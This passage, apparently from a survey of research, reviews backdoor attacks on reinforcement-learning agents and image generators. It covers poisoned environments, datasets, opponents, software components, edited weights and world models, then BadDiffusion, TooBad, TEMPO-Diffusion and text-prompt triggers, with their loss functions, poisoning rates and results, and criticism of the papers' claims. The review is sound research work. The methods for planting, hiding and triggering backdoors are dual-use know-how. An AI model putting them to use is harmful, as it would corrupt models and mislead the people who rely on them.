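The trigger reduced the victims' winning rate by 17 to 37 percentage points. The largest fall, in the humanoid race, overstates the attack's success, because the victim also lost less often and 69.3% of the triggered games ended in a tie. Without the trigger, the victims won about as often as ordinary agents in three of the games, but in sumo they won 28.1% of the time, compared with 35.5% for ordinary agents.

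A longer pause works better but is easier to notice. In the four-legged race, the victim won 40.9% of games after a pause of five steps and 5.0% after a pause of 100. The attack also needs much more poisoning than TrojDRL. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the victim in this race still won 44.2% of triggered games, and at 40% it won 26.0%. Retraining the victims on 1,000 normal games raised their win rate under the trigger by 6.8 to 15.2 percentage points in three types of game and lowered it by 4.9 points in the humanoid race. Another 500 rounds of training made almost no difference.

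### Patterns that the environment produces

An opponent's pause is an in-distribution trigger, because an opponent can also stand still in an ordinary game. Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, planted such triggers in three common environments by treating the normal task and the backdoor as two tasks for one agent to learn. These triggers can appear by accident, so the attacker must choose a rare one.

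In *Backdoors in DRL*, Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025) built four environments to study this. As in the Boxing experiment, the attacker controls the training and poisons two of ten parallel copies of the environment.

*LavaWorld* is a grid in which the agent must walk from one corner to a green goal in the opposite corner. A line of lava with a single gap crosses the grid, and stepping into lava ends the episode. The agent can move forward or turn. It sees only a 7×7 block of squares in front of it, with each square described by numbers. The trigger multiplies these numbers by a constant or adds a constant to them. The environment never does this by itself, so LavaWorld is the only one of the four environments whose trigger is not in-distribution. In the poisoned copies, the agent earns a reward for entering lava and nothing for reaching the goal.

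*Randomized LavaWorld* scatters ten lava squares over the grid. The trigger is five of them forming a cross, and when it appears, the agent must walk into one of those five squares. This cross can arise by chance, though rarely. Ashcraft and colleagues started each agent on a smaller, clean grid with five lava squares and introduced the poisoned copies once it had learned to reach the goal.

In *Colorful Memory*, the agent starts in a room with either a ball or a key, walks down a corridor, and must choose the matching object at the end. It can never see all three objects at once, so a policy that uses only the current observation cannot solve the task. Ashcraft and colleagues added gated recurrent units, which, like an LSTM, carry information from step to step. Training took hundreds of millions of frames, compared with at most five million in LavaWorld.

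The walls in Colorful Memory have random colours, and the trigger is a particular sequence of them that is meant to make the agent choose the wrong object. With six colours and nine squares at the far end of the corridor, there are 6⁹, or about ten million, possible patterns, so the trigger is very unlikely to appear by chance. Some agents had a trigger of only three squares in the starting room, which has 216 possible patterns. These agents had to remember the trigger as well as the object. A user who ran 500 test episodes would have about a 90% chance of seeing that trigger at least once, although a few wrong choices in 500 might not arouse suspicion.

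At first, the backdoored agents often chose the wrong object when the walls merely resembled the trigger. Ashcraft and colleagues reduced these errors by making half of the clean copies differ from the trigger pattern by only a few squares.

The fourth environment, *Modified Safety Gymnasium*, has continuous movement. A three-wheeled robot must drive to a green circle and avoid a red one while blocks wander around it. A simulated laser scanner gives it the angles and distances of these objects. The trigger is two blocks that stay close to the robot at fixed angles, and the target behaviour is to drive to the red circle. A real-world attacker might produce the trigger by moving two objects alongside the robot. Blocks that wander at random may form the pattern for an instant but would rarely hold it. Ashcraft and colleagues still count the trigger as in-distribution because their network receives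 only one moment of input at a time, though they concede that the term lacks a rigorous definition.

When triggered, the best backdoored agents showed the target behaviour in 98% of episodes in LavaWorld, 93% in Randomized LavaWorld, 100% in Colorful Memory and 98% in Safety Gymnasium. Clean agents in the last two environments did so in at most 5% of episodes. But outside Safety Gymnasium, Ashcraft and colleagues calculated these figures only for agents that had already passed a threshold, which was 100% for Colorful Memory.

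A larger set of training runs gives a better estimate of how often an attacker would succeed. In Randomized LavaWorld, all 496 clean agents learned the task to a 95% success rate, but only 99 of 741 poisoned agents (13.4%) learned the backdoor to that standard. The proportion was 53.8% in LavaWorld, 67.2% in Colorful Memory and 99.6% in Safety Gymnasium. Ashcraft and colleagues conclude that in-distribution triggers can be harder to learn. Their figures support this for Randomized LavaWorld, where the agent must tell a cross of lava squares from other clumps of lava, but not as a general rule, since agents learned the other two in-distribution triggers more often than the artificial one in LavaWorld.

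### Recorded datasets

An attacker who supplies recorded data does not need to control the training. *Offline* reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed collection of records, each containing an observation, an action and a reward, so an untrained car or robot does not have to experiment. Anyone can publish such a collection. In *BAFFLE*, Gong and colleagues plant a backdoor by altering all three parts of some records, without access to the environment or the learning algorithm.

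Gong and colleagues train a second agent on the dataset to *minimise* its return, because reasonable policies usually produced the data, which therefore contain few very bad actions to copy. They then pick 10% of the records at random, add the trigger to each observation, replace the action with the one this bad agent would take, and set the reward to a value higher than three quarters of those in the dataset. This value is within the natural range, so a check for extreme rewards would not flag it. If they only added the trigger to a record and lowered its reward, the agent trained on it would learn to avoid the recorded action when it sees the trigger, but not which harmful action to take instead.

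The experiments covered nine offline learning algorithms and four tasks. In three tasks, a simulated robot must run or hop forwards (Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Walker2D), and in the fourth, a simulated car must stay in its lane (Carla-Lane). Without the trigger, poisoned agents performed 3.4% worse on average. When the trigger was present for 20 steps in a row, their average return fell by 63.2% in Hopper, 53.9% in Half-Cheetah, 64.7% in Walker2D and 47.4% in Carla-Lane. The same triggers had only a minor effect on clean agents.

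Twenty consecutive steps did far more damage than 20 steps spread evenly over the episode. The evenly spread steps reduced the return in Half-Cheetah by only 12.9%. A robot can probably recover its balance after one bad movement but not after 20 in a row.

Gong and colleagues conclude that none of the nine algorithms is immune, but some of their agents had barely learned the task. In Carla-Lane, five of the nine had a return below 50 even without the trigger, compared with 440 for the best clean agent. These five account for much of the average loss. The other four lost about a third of their performance, and the return of the best of them fell only from 420 to 379. Further training on clean records barely weakened the backdoors, changing performance under the trigger by −0.9% to 8.1%, depending on the task.

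BAFFLE makes a backdoor easier to plant but not easier to trigger. For the robots, the trigger sets three velocity readings to their median values, so the attacker would have to tamper with the sensors. For the car, the trigger is a white patch in the top left corner of the camera image. Gong and colleagues suggest that an attacker could put a small sign by the road. However, a real sign would move across the image and grow as the car approached, while the patch in the experiment stayed in one place.

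*UBA-ORL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a way to hide such a backdoor until after the user has tested the agent. It exploits *machine unlearning*, which removes the influence of particular records from a trained model, for example because a contributor has withdrawn them under a privacy law. The attacker uploads a batch of backdoor records like BAFFLE's and a batch of camouflage records, which have the same trigger and the same high reward but keep the original, sensible actions. The camouflage records counteract the backdoor records, so the trigger has little effect after training. When the provider unlearns the camouflage batch at the attacker's request, the backdoor becomes active.

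In tests with three algorithms on Hopper and Walker2D, a trigger of up to ten steps reduced the return by 10.1% on average before Wang and colleagues deleted the camouflage records, and by about 33.5% afterwards. When they deleted the same number of clean records instead, the damage fell in four of the six cases and rose slightly in two, so the larger drop seems to come from removing the camouflage.

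The attack was weaker in some cases than on average. With one algorithm on Hopper, the trigger already reduced the return by 26.0% before the deletion, which a careful test might reveal. With another algorithm on Walker2D, the deletion hardly changed the return under the trigger, which went from 1,822 to 1,777. The measured damage grew mainly because the agent's return without the trigger rose from 1,716 to 2,654. In most tests, "deletion" meant retraining from scratch without the camouflage. A faster, approximate method also activated the backdoor in all three cases that Wang and colleagues tried.

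The attack works only if the provider tracks each batch and lets a contributor delete one batch while keeping another. If the provider only deletes all of a contributor's data at once, the backdoor records are deleted too. Wang and colleagues also tuned the mix of backdoor and camouflage records separately for each case. They argue that uploading poisoned data is the more practical part of the attack. This is true of planting the backdoor, but the attacker still has to produce the trigger after deployment, which requires control over six of the robot's velocity readings.

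### Supplied opponents and team-mates

Developers often train an agent against an opponent they have downloaded. In the Supply-Chain Backdoor attack, Liu and colleagues use such an opponent to plant the backdoor. The opponent sees only what a normal opponent would see, makes only legal moves, and cannot read or change the victim's observations, rewards or policy.

The supplied opponent usually plays to win, but occasionally it makes a short sequence of moves that serves as the trigger. A separate network then infers the victim's actions from changes in the game. If the victim happens to make the target moves, the opponent starts to lose on purpose; otherwise it goes back to playing normally. For the deliberate losing, Liu and colleagues trained a policy to lose quickly even against a player who is trying not to win. The opponent stops losing once it has given up a set amount of reward, so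 that its behaviour doesn't become too obvious.

This attack poisons the victim's training through the game's own rewards. Suppose that a win gives a reward of +1 and a loss −1, and that the players are evenly matched, so the victim's expected return is 0. If the opponent loses on purpose whenever the victim makes the target moves after the trigger, those moves lead to a return of nearly +1, while other responses still lead to about 0. The victim correctly learns that the target moves lead to wins against this opponent. It will then make them against other opponents who know the trigger and will not lose on purpose. All the rewards stay within the game's normal range, so the check that would catch SleeperNets would not detect this attack.

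The attacker cannot force the victim to try the target moves, so the victim has to discover them while exploring. With five possible actions and a target sequence of three, an agent acting at random would perform the sequence once in 125 attempts on average. Long target sequences should therefore be difficult to plant.

*Fox in the Henhouse*, published at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, reports a peak attack success rate above 90% and an 80% fall in the victim's return, with 3% of the training data corrupted. The peak is a best case, but the result matters because the attacker needs so little access before and after deployment. An opponent can use the backdoor sparingly by adding another network to select when triggering it would bring the most benefit.

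Liu and colleagues also extend the attack to cooperative games, where agents work as a team. An earlier attack on teams, MARNet, poisons the rewards during training and, according to Liu and colleagues, also requires access to the victim's observations after deployment. An attacker who supplies a team-mate would need to do neither. Cooperative settings could matter in practice, for instance if robots from different manufacturers have to work together, but researchers have studied them less than games between opponents.

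### Software components and finished weights

Training an agent also requires software that most users never inspect. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) hide their first attack, TrojanentRL, in the *rollout buffer*, which stores an agent's recent experience until the learning algorithm uses it. The malicious version checks for a white pixel in the corner of the image and changes the stored observations and rewards so that the agent learns the backdoor.

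The attacker doesn't have to break into the victim's computer, because the victim installs the component. Vyas and colleagues mention a real precedent, torchtriton, a malicious package that attackers slipped into the installation of a popular machine-learning library. But once the component is running, it can change much the same things as TrojDRL, so the attack shows a different way to gain access more than a way to succeed without it.

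The backdoor can also survive complete retraining, because the same buffer plants it again even if the user discards the agent and trains a new one with a different network. Vyas and colleagues therefore claim that the attack withstands every defence that relies on retraining. The claim holds only if the defender keeps using the compromised buffer, since replacing it with a clean copy would remove the source of the backdoor.

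Their second attack, InfrectroRL, alters an agent that somebody else has trained. The attacker downloads the agent, changes a few weights and uploads it under a similar name, without needing any training data. The attacker selects one neuron in each layer of the network, and together these neurons form a switch. The first responds to the trigger pixels, and each later one depends on the one before it, until the signal reaches the target action. For example, the first neuron could add up four pixel values between 0 and 1 and subtract 3.9, so that its output is positive only if all four pixels are almost white and ordinary images would leave the switch off. The changes take minutes of computing time, compared with hours or days for attacks that train the agent.

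In the version Vyas and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2026, both attacks rival the leading training-time attacks on six Atari games. Both still use altered pixels as the trigger, so someone has to tamper with the image after deployment, which is easy in an emulator but would be harder with a robot's camera.

### Learned world models

Some agents choose their actions using a *world model*, a network that predicts how the surroundings will change and what rewards will follow. The agent can try out actions in these predictions before it takes one. World models are expensive to train, so downloading one is attractive. In *TrojanWorld*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who trains and publishes the world model but leaves the part that selects actions unchanged.

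The trigger is a magenta sphere in the scene, and the agent sees it through its normal camera. Nothing can collide with the sphere, and it does not affect the rewards. After deployment, the attacker only has to place the sphere and needs no access to the image data. Huang and colleagues call it a physical trigger, although they tested it in simulators.

They start with a clean agent and retrain only its world model, with three aims. First, when the sphere is visible, the model's predictions should lead the unchanged decision-making part to choose the attacker's target action. If that part is a network that outputs an action directly, they minimise the squared difference between its output and the target. If it is a planner that compares possible sequences of actions, they use a loss of the form

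max(0, η + G(b) − G(a⁺))

where G(a⁺) is the predicted score of a plan that begins with the target action, G(b) is the score of a competing plan, and η is the margin by which the target should win. If the competing plan scores 8, the target plan 5 and the margin is 1, the loss is 4. Training reduces it by changing the predictions until the target plan scores at least one point more than its rival.

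The second aim is to keep the agent's decisions close to the original agent's when there is no sphere. The third is to make the target behaviour continue for some time after the sphere disappears. A brief trigger then has a lasting effect, as in BACKDOORL, but here the attacker achieves this by training the world model on what happens after the trigger is gone.

Huang and colleagues tested three agents (TD-MPC2, DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer) on four sets of simulated control tasks. The backdoored agents kept at least 98.8% of their clean performance, and in the best result their actions differed from the target by 0.026. The training objective defines this difference as a mean square, and on that scale 0.026 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.16 in each component of the action. The experiment supports the claim that an object in the scene can trigger such a backdoor, but not the claim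 that an outsider with little access could plant one, because the attacker has full control over how the world model is trained.

The table compares what each attacker needs to plant the backdoor with what it takes to trigger it.

| Attack | Access for planting | How the trigger reaches the agent | Poisoning rate | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACKDOORL | Trains the policy | Opponent stands still | 10% to 40% tested in one game | Winning rate falls by 17 to 37 points |
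| LavaWorld | Trains the policy | Altered observation | 20% of environments | 98% success in selected agents |
| Randomized LavaWorld | Trains the policy | Cross of lava squares | 20% of environments | 93% success in selected agents |
| Colorful Memory | Trains the policy | Wall colours | 20% of environments | 100% success in selected agents |
| Safety Gymnasium | Trains the policy | Two blocks near the robot | 20% of environments | 98% success |
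| BAFFLE | Edits a dataset | Altered sensor readings or image | 10% of records | Return falls by 47.4% to 64.7% |
| UBA-ORL | Uploads records, then has some deleted | Altered sensor readings | At most 10% in five cases and 15% in one, with camouflage | Average loss of return rises from 10.1% to 33.5% |
| Supply-Chain Backdoor | Supplies a practice opponent | Opponent's legal moves | 3% | Peak success above 90%, return down 80% |
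| TrojanentRL | Supplies a software component | Altered pixel | Acts in every training run that uses the component | Rivals training-time attacks on six Atari games |
| InfrectroRL | Edits finished weights | Altered pixels | No training data needed | Rivals training-time attacks on six Atari games |
| TrojanWorld | Trains the world model | Object in the scene | Attacker runs the training | Actions within 0.026 of the target at best |

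## Experiments on image generators triggered through their noise or image input

Many image generators start from random noise, and attackers can plant backdoors that respond to a pattern in it. These backdoors work very reliably in experiments, but researchers disagree about whether anyone could trigger them on another person's machine.

### Rare inputs to GANs and autoencoders

The earliest attacks of this kind targeted GANs and autoencoders. They include BAAAN, by Salem and colleagues (2020), and *The Devil is in the GAN*, by Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2022).

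A GAN turns its latent input z into an image in a single pass. To plant a backdoor, an attacker can choose one particular input z* and retrain the generator G to minimise

average of ‖G(z) − G₀(z)‖² over random z, plus λ‖G(z*) − y‖²

where G₀ is the original generator and y is the image that the attacker wants. The first term keeps ordinary outputs as they were, the second ties z* to the target image, and λ sets the balance between them.

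Looking at random samples is unlikely to reveal such a backdoor. Suppose that z consists of 100 numbers from a standard normal distribution, and that the backdoor responds only if every number is within 0.5 of the corresponding number in z*. The distribution is densest at zero, so z* is easiest to hit if all its numbers are zero. Even then, each number has a 38% chance of being close enough, and the chance that all 100 are is 0.383¹⁰⁰, less than one in 10⁴¹. A real network's response has no such sharp boundary, so a careless attacker might also distort the outputs for nearby inputs, but the first term of the loss discourages this.

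An autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Because its input is an image, an attacker can use a patch in the picture as the trigger, as in BadNets, and doesn't need to control any random numbers.

### BadDiffusion

A diffusion model removes noise over many steps, so an attacker has to change what the model learns at each step. In *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, Chou, Chen and Ho (2022) introduced BadDiffusion, which they describe as the first backdoor attack on the diffusion process. Their attacker is a model supplier who retrains a published model and releases the result.

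In ordinary training, the forward process shrinks an image towards zero while adding noise, so every image ends as noise centred on zero. BadDiffusion keeps this process for clean samples and uses a second one for poisoned samples:

x′_t = √ᾱ_t · y + (1 − √ᾱ_t) · r + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here y is the target image and r is a training image with the trigger pasted onto it. For a pixel with a target value of 1 and a trigger value of −0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, the mean is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25 when the signal coefficient √ᾱ_t is 0.5. The mean starts near 1 and moves to −0.5 by the last step, so the process ends as noise centred on the trigger. In the ordinary process, the mean for a pixel with a value of 1 would be 0.5 at the same point and 0 at the end.

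The network must learn to reverse both processes. For clean samples, it still predicts the noise ε. For poisoned samples, the training loss compares its prediction with ε + k_t · r, where

k_t = (1 − √α_t) · √(1 − ᾱ_t) / (1 − α_t)

and α_t is the factor for a single step, while ᾱ_t is the product of these factors up to step t. If α_t is 0.99 in the example, k_t is about 0.43, and the network has to predict ε − 0.22. When the model generates an image, the program subtracts a multiple of this prediction. Subtracting the extra −0.22 nudges the pixel upwards, away from the trigger and towards the target. The nudge is only about 0.0025 in this step, but such shifts add up over a thousand steps.

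The attacker activates the backdoor by adding the trigger to the starting noise and running the ordinary generation program. The network could not detect the trigger from one shifted pixel, since ordinary noise often falls below −0.5. But the main triggers measured 14×14 pixels. In one colour channel, the average of 196 ordinary noise values has a standard deviation of 1/14, or about 0.07, so shifting all of them by 0.5 moves the average by seven standard deviations. The network can easily detect such a shift, and ordinary noise almost never produces it.

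Chou and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and CelebA-HQ, a set of portraits. On CIFAR-10, the triggers were a grey box and a stop sign, and the targets included pictures of a shoe and a hat. On CelebA-HQ, a pair of glasses triggered a picture of a cat.

Chou and colleagues measured clean performance with the *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID). A pre-trained classifier converts each image into a list of features, and FID compares the statistics of these features in generated and real images. For a single feature with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, FID is (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)². The full version also accounts for how the features vary together. A lower score is better. Because FID summarises thousands of images, a behaviour that almost never appears in them barely affects it. To measure attack success, they generated 10,000 images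 from triggered noise and calculated the mean squared difference between their pixels and those of the target image.

The table gives the results for the grey box and the hat, after 50 passes through the training data.

| Poisoning rate | FID without the trigger | Squared error from the target with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (original model) | 14.83 | 0.241 |
| 5% | 8.53 | 0.158 |
| 10% | 8.81 | 0.0070 |
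| 20% | 8.89 | 0.000012 |
| 50% | 10.25 | 0.000015 |
| 90% | 19.09 | 0.0000098 |

Chou and colleagues seem too generous in concluding that a poisoning rate of 5% is enough in most settings. At 5%, the error for the hat was only a third lower than with no backdoor. Across all ten pairs of triggers and targets, the error was between 0.051 and 0.166 at 5% and below 0.01 at 10%. But more training can make up for less poisoning. A model they trained from scratch, with 400 passes through the data, reached an error of 0.000003 for the hat at a poisoning rate of 5%, although its FID was worse, at 18.01.

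The extra training may explain the retrained models' lower FID, and the baseline is unclear, so the lower score does not show that a backdoor improves a generator. Chou and colleagues report an FID of 28.59 for a model retrained on clean images alone and call this better than the original's 14.83, although a higher FID is worse. On the portraits, a poisoning rate of 20% gave an error of 0.0033, and FID fell from 8.43 to 7.43.

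The attack also depends on the *sampler*, the procedure that turns the network's predictions into an image. Truong and colleagues explain that a sampler called DDIM saves time by skipping steps. With a stop sign as both trigger and target, a poisoning rate of 10% gave an error of 0.0095 with the ordinary sampler but 0.128 with DDIM. The error without a backdoor was 0.148, so a user who chose DDIM for speed would have largely disabled the backdoor by accident.

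### Other targets, other models and optimised triggers

Later attacks use a similar method. In *TooBad*, Truong and Le (2026) write the poisoned process as a(t) · target + b(t) · noise + c(t) · trigger, where the schedules a, b and c differ between attacks. In the one-pixel example, these are 0.5, 0.87 and 0.5. The target in BadDiffusion is always one exact image, whereas TrojDiff (Chen, Song and Li, 2023) offers "diverse targets", according to its title. VillanDiffusion, a second attack by Chou, Chen and Ho, extends the range of models. Truong and Le describe it as a unified framework for different variants of diffusion models, including DDIM.

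TooBad takes its injection method from VillanDiffusion but first searches for a better trigger. Truong and Le noticed that some triggers work much better than others under the same training. They therefore look for a pattern that already steers the clean model towards the target, so that the backdoor training has less to change. They adjust the trigger to reduce the squared difference, at a random step t, between the target image with noise added by the forward process and what the clean model produces from triggered noise. To keep the trigger inconspicuous, they change at most a fifth of the noise values, each by no more than 0.15. The search takes about five minutes, compared with two hours for the backdoor training.

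The next table compares TooBad with VillanDiffusion and UIBDiffusion on CIFAR-10, with a hat as the target image. Like TooBad, UIBDiffusion uses a learned trigger, but it optimises the trigger using a classifier. The attack success rate is the share of triggered images that closely match the target.

| Poisoning rate | VillanDiffusion | UIBDiffusion | TooBad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 68% |
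| 1% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| 2% | 1% | 2% | 94% |
| 5% | 38% | 16% | 98% |
| 10% | 96% | 74% | 99% |

On CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, a poisoning rate of 0.2% is 100 images. VillanDiffusion's 38% success at a 5% rate also fits BadDiffusion's weak results at that rate. With noise-conditioned score networks, another type of diffusion model, every attack needed far more poisoning. TooBad reached 69% success at a 25% rate, and the other two failed completely at rates below 50%.

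Truong and Le argue that low poisoning rates make the attack more practical because an attacker can usually alter only a small part of the training data. But their attacker also changes the training process, which someone who only supplies data cannot do. An attacker who runs the training can poison as many images as they like, and a user who downloads the finished model never sees those images. Such an attacker benefits more clearly from TooBad's speed. It needed three to five passes through the data at a 5% poisoning rate, whereas the older attacks needed 30 to 50 at 10%.

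### Who can choose the noise?

In *TEMPO-Diffusion*, Aiken, Branco and colleagues (2026) object that attacks like these have little practical value, however well hidden the trigger, because an attacker cannot choose the starting noise on a victim's machine. They argue that a realistic backdoor must activate naturally, at a rate the attacker can control.

The objection is strong when a model makes pictures from noise alone. An attacker who has taken over the program that samples the noise could usually replace the finished picture instead, without any backdoor. The same applies to an online image-generation service, which controls both the noise and the images it sends its customers.

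It is weaker when the user gives the model an image. In *inpainting*, the model fills in a missing or damaged part of a picture, and the trigger can be elsewhere in that picture. The user might have downloaded the picture or received it from a customer. Chou and colleagues tested a BadDiffusion model on images with added noise, missing lines or a missing box. The model repaired images that had no trigger and produced the attacker's target when the image contained a stop sign.

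The first of these tests resembles image-to-image generation, in which a program adds noise to a user's picture and the model turns it into a new version. Image-to-image generation usually involves much more noise than a repair, however, so the test does not show how well a trigger would survive it. In both uses, the attacker only has to get a picture to the user. But if the model returns the same unrelated image instead of a repaired photograph, the user can see that something is wrong the first time the backdoor is triggered. Such a backdoor may be enough to embarrass a company or disrupt its service, but it does not suit an attack that has to stay hidden.

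### Triggers that ordinary noise contains

Another answer to the objection is that the trigger can occur by chance. Aiken and colleagues had tried this in an earlier attack, DevilDiffusion, which responds to uncommon noise patterns that occur without anyone inserting them. How often this happens depends strongly on the size of the pattern. The average of a 4×4 patch of ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, so in one colour channel a shift of −0.5 is only two standard deviations from normal, and about 2% of patches would be at least that low. For a 14×14 patch, the same shift would be seven standard deviations. In tests of TEMPO-Diffusion on German traffic signs, ordinary noise triggered the backdoor in about 15% of images with a 4×4 pattern and about 1% with an 8×8 pattern.

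TEMPO-Diffusion targets people who train classifiers on generated images. When the user asks the generator for pictures of each class, some of the pictures for one class, the victim class, contain a small magenta square. A classifier trained on these pictures learns to associate the square with that class. The attacker can later trigger the classifier by showing it a magenta square, without needing access to the generator's noise.

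Aiken and colleagues train the generator on the noise pattern with every class but give it a malicious target only for the victim class, so it learns to ignore the pattern for other classes. They also confine the pattern to some of the generation steps, for example steps 750 to 250, counting down from 1,000. Patterns worked much better in the first or middle part of generation than in the last 500 steps, which have too little influence on the picture.

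They tested three versions of the attack on CIFAR-10, the German signs and a new collection of Canadian and US signs. With ordinary noise, the square appeared in 2.7% to 28.5% of the pictures for the victim class, depending on the dataset, the version and which of two samplers they used. It appeared in well under 1% of the pictures for other classes.

In the *all-to-one* version, the affected pictures show other classes, so the classifier should learn that anything with a magenta square belongs to the victim class. With the ordinary sampler, the resulting classifiers' attack success rate was 95.0% on CIFAR-10, 98.5% on the German signs and 86.9% on the North American signs. With DDIM, it was 69.4%, 79.0% and 96.5%. Classifiers trained on clean data gave the attacker's answer in at most 11.6% of the same tests, which is close to chance for CIFAR-10's ten classes. On CIFAR-10 with the ordinary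 sampler, the square appeared in 15% of the 5,000 pictures for the victim class, or about 750 pictures, which made up 1.5% of the classifier's training set.

Aiken and colleagues state that poisoning lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 12%, but their results table shows a loss of only 0.8 to 4.7 percentage points. The other two versions were less successful. In the *same-class* version, the pictures show the correct class and differ only in having the square, which should make them harder to spot. On the German signs, however, success was only 28.4% with the ordinary sampler and 17.6% with DDIM. In the *one-to-one* version, the square was meant to change the classifier's answer for one class only, but it affected other classes too, and Aiken and colleagues accept that their attack cannot yet avoid this.

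Ordinary testing can reveal a trigger that occurs in ordinary noise. In the all-to-one version, the square appeared in at least 6.2% of the pictures for the victim class, so a user who looked at 50 of them would have about a 96% chance of seeing a bright square with the wrong object. The square was 8×8 pixels, a sixteenth of the area of a CIFAR-10 picture. Aiken and colleagues chose it because a program could count it easily, and they say that subtler marks would be possible. They did not show that a subtler mark would carry over to a classifier equally well.

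### Generators that always include the trigger

The attack in *Data-Chain Backdoor* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses no noise trigger. The attacker adds a faint pattern to the training images of one class and leaves the labels correct. The generator learns the pattern as part of the class and reproduces it whenever a user asks for that class. A classifier trained on the generated images learns to associate the pattern with the class, so the attacker can make it misclassify any other image by adding the pattern.

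Strictly speaking, the backdoor is in the classifier, because the generator needs no trigger. The objection about noise access therefore doesn't apply. If the generator is trained from scratch, the attack also needs no change to the training procedure, so a data supplier could in principle carry it out, although Lu and colleagues assume the attacker provides the finished generator. But in the strongest version, the attacker must alter every image of the chosen class, which in CIFAR-10 is a tenth of the dataset.

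Lu and colleagues tested five patterns on CIFAR-10, training each classifier on equal numbers of real and generated images. For comparison, they also added the patterns directly to the classifier's own data at an equivalent rate of 5%. A simple striped pattern succeeded 99.6% of the time through the generator, compared with 96.8% for direct poisoning. Patterns that depend on fine detail worked less well through the generator. Narcissus fell from 98.8% to 63.3%, and COMBAT from 97.7% to 75.0%. When the attacker altered only half of the images in the class, the striped pattern's success through the generator dropped to 76.3%, because the generator reproduced it less consistently. With every image in the class altered, clean accuracy was between 94.2% and 94.4%, slightly higher than the 93.8% of a classifier trained on the real images alone.

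Lu and colleagues also adapted Stable Diffusion, a widely used pretrained text-to-image model, using ten classes of larger photographs. Simply retraining it on images with the COMBAT pattern gave an attack success rate of 2.5%. They offer three reasons for this low rate: the model's earlier training makes new fine detail harder to learn, the compressed form it uses for images loses such detail, and the denoising steps tend to smooth away whatever remains.

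They therefore redesigned the pattern to survive blurring and to be the same in every image. They also changed the training loss to keep images with and without the pattern apart, and to preserve the model's normal behaviour for other classes. Success rose to 46.5%, but without the loss change that protected other classes, the pattern spread to them and success fell to 0.2%. The striped pattern reached 63.7%. When attacking the classifier in these tests, Lu and colleagues made the stripes a quarter stronger than in the generator's training data and the redesigned pattern two and a half times stronger, so success rates at the original strength might be lower.

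The attack also works when real images are scarce, which is when generated ones are most useful. In one test, Lu and colleagues trained classifiers on five real photographs and 800 generated ones per class. The poisoned images raised clean accuracy by more than 10%, so a user judging them by clean accuracy would have good reason to keep them.

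## Experiments on image generators triggered through the text prompt

Text in the prompt can trigger a backdoor in a text-to-image model, so the attacker does not need to control the starting noise. The user might copy a prompt containing the trigger from a website, or get the trigger from a tool that suggests better wording. Some of the triggers below are ordinary phrases that users might type on their own.

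### How a prompt steers the picture

Nearly all of these experiments used Stable Diffusion. Its *text encoder*, taken from a model called CLIP, splits the prompt into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each into a list of numbers called an embedding. Its *denoiser* then removes noise step by step from a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder expands at the end.

The two parts are connected in the denoiser's *cross-attention* layers. These layers multiply each token's embedding c by two weight matrices to get a key and a value. Each position in the picture produces a query, and the better the query matches a token's key, the more of that token's value the position receives. In "a car on a beach", positions in the middle of the picture might take most of their information from "car" and those at the bottom from "beach".

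At every step, the program runs the denoiser once with the prompt and once without it, and exaggerates the difference:

prediction = ε(no prompt) + s · (ε(prompt) − ε(no prompt))

If the guidance weight s is 5 and the model predicts 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, the guided prediction is 0.2 + 5 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.7. Guidance therefore amplifies the effect of anything the model has learned to associate with a prompt, including anything an attacker planted.

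### Look-alike characters in the text encoder

Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, changed only the text encoder. Their main trigger is a character, such as the Cyrillic "о", that looks identical to a Latin letter but has a different computer code, so the encoder receives a different token.

The attacker starts with two copies of the encoder and freezes one. The other is trained to give any prompt containing the trigger, a Cyrillic letter, the same embedding that the frozen copy gives to a prompt the attacker has chosen. A prompt about a boat on a lake that contains the letter then produces a picture of the singer Rick Astley. A second loss term keeps the embeddings of ordinary prompts close to the original ones. In another version of the attack, the trigger only adds an attribute, for example by making the picture black and white.

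The attack needs English text but no images, and planting one backdoor took about 100 seconds on a single graphics processor. Struppek and colleagues put up to 32 backdoors in one encoder. Image quality on normal prompts did not decline, and the encoder's accuracy on a standard image-recognition test fell only slightly.

They give no attack success rate because, they argue, such a model's behaviour is too qualitative to measure that way. Instead, they measured how closely the triggered embeddings and pictures matched the attacker's prompt, and the pictures still matched well with 32 backdoors. Parts of the user's prompt sometimes remained visible in the pictures until they replaced more than one letter. Added attributes sometimes failed on subjects with a very distinctive appearance, such as celebrities.

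This attack can only redirect the denoiser to pictures it can already make. Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, regard this as a serious limit. The limit matters if the attacker wants an exact logo in a fixed place, but much less if the target is a subject that words can describe. A program that scans prompts for non-Latin letters would catch the Cyrillic trigger, but not the emoji or acronym triggers that the attack can also use.

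### Retraining the denoiser

Zhai and colleagues' attack, BadT2I, retrains the denoiser to add a fixed patch of pixels to the picture, replace one object with another, or change the picture's style.

To replace dogs with cats in the generated images, the attacker takes captioned pictures of cats, changes "cat" to "dog" in each caption and adds the trigger. The denoiser receives a noisy cat picture with the altered caption and is trained to match the prediction that a frozen clean copy makes with the original caption. On clean pictures of dogs, it is also trained to match the frozen copy, which preserves normal behaviour. This version needs at most 500 pictures, and some versions of the attack need as few as 2,000 training steps. The attacker controls the training process and changes its loss, although the paper's title includes the words "data poisoning".

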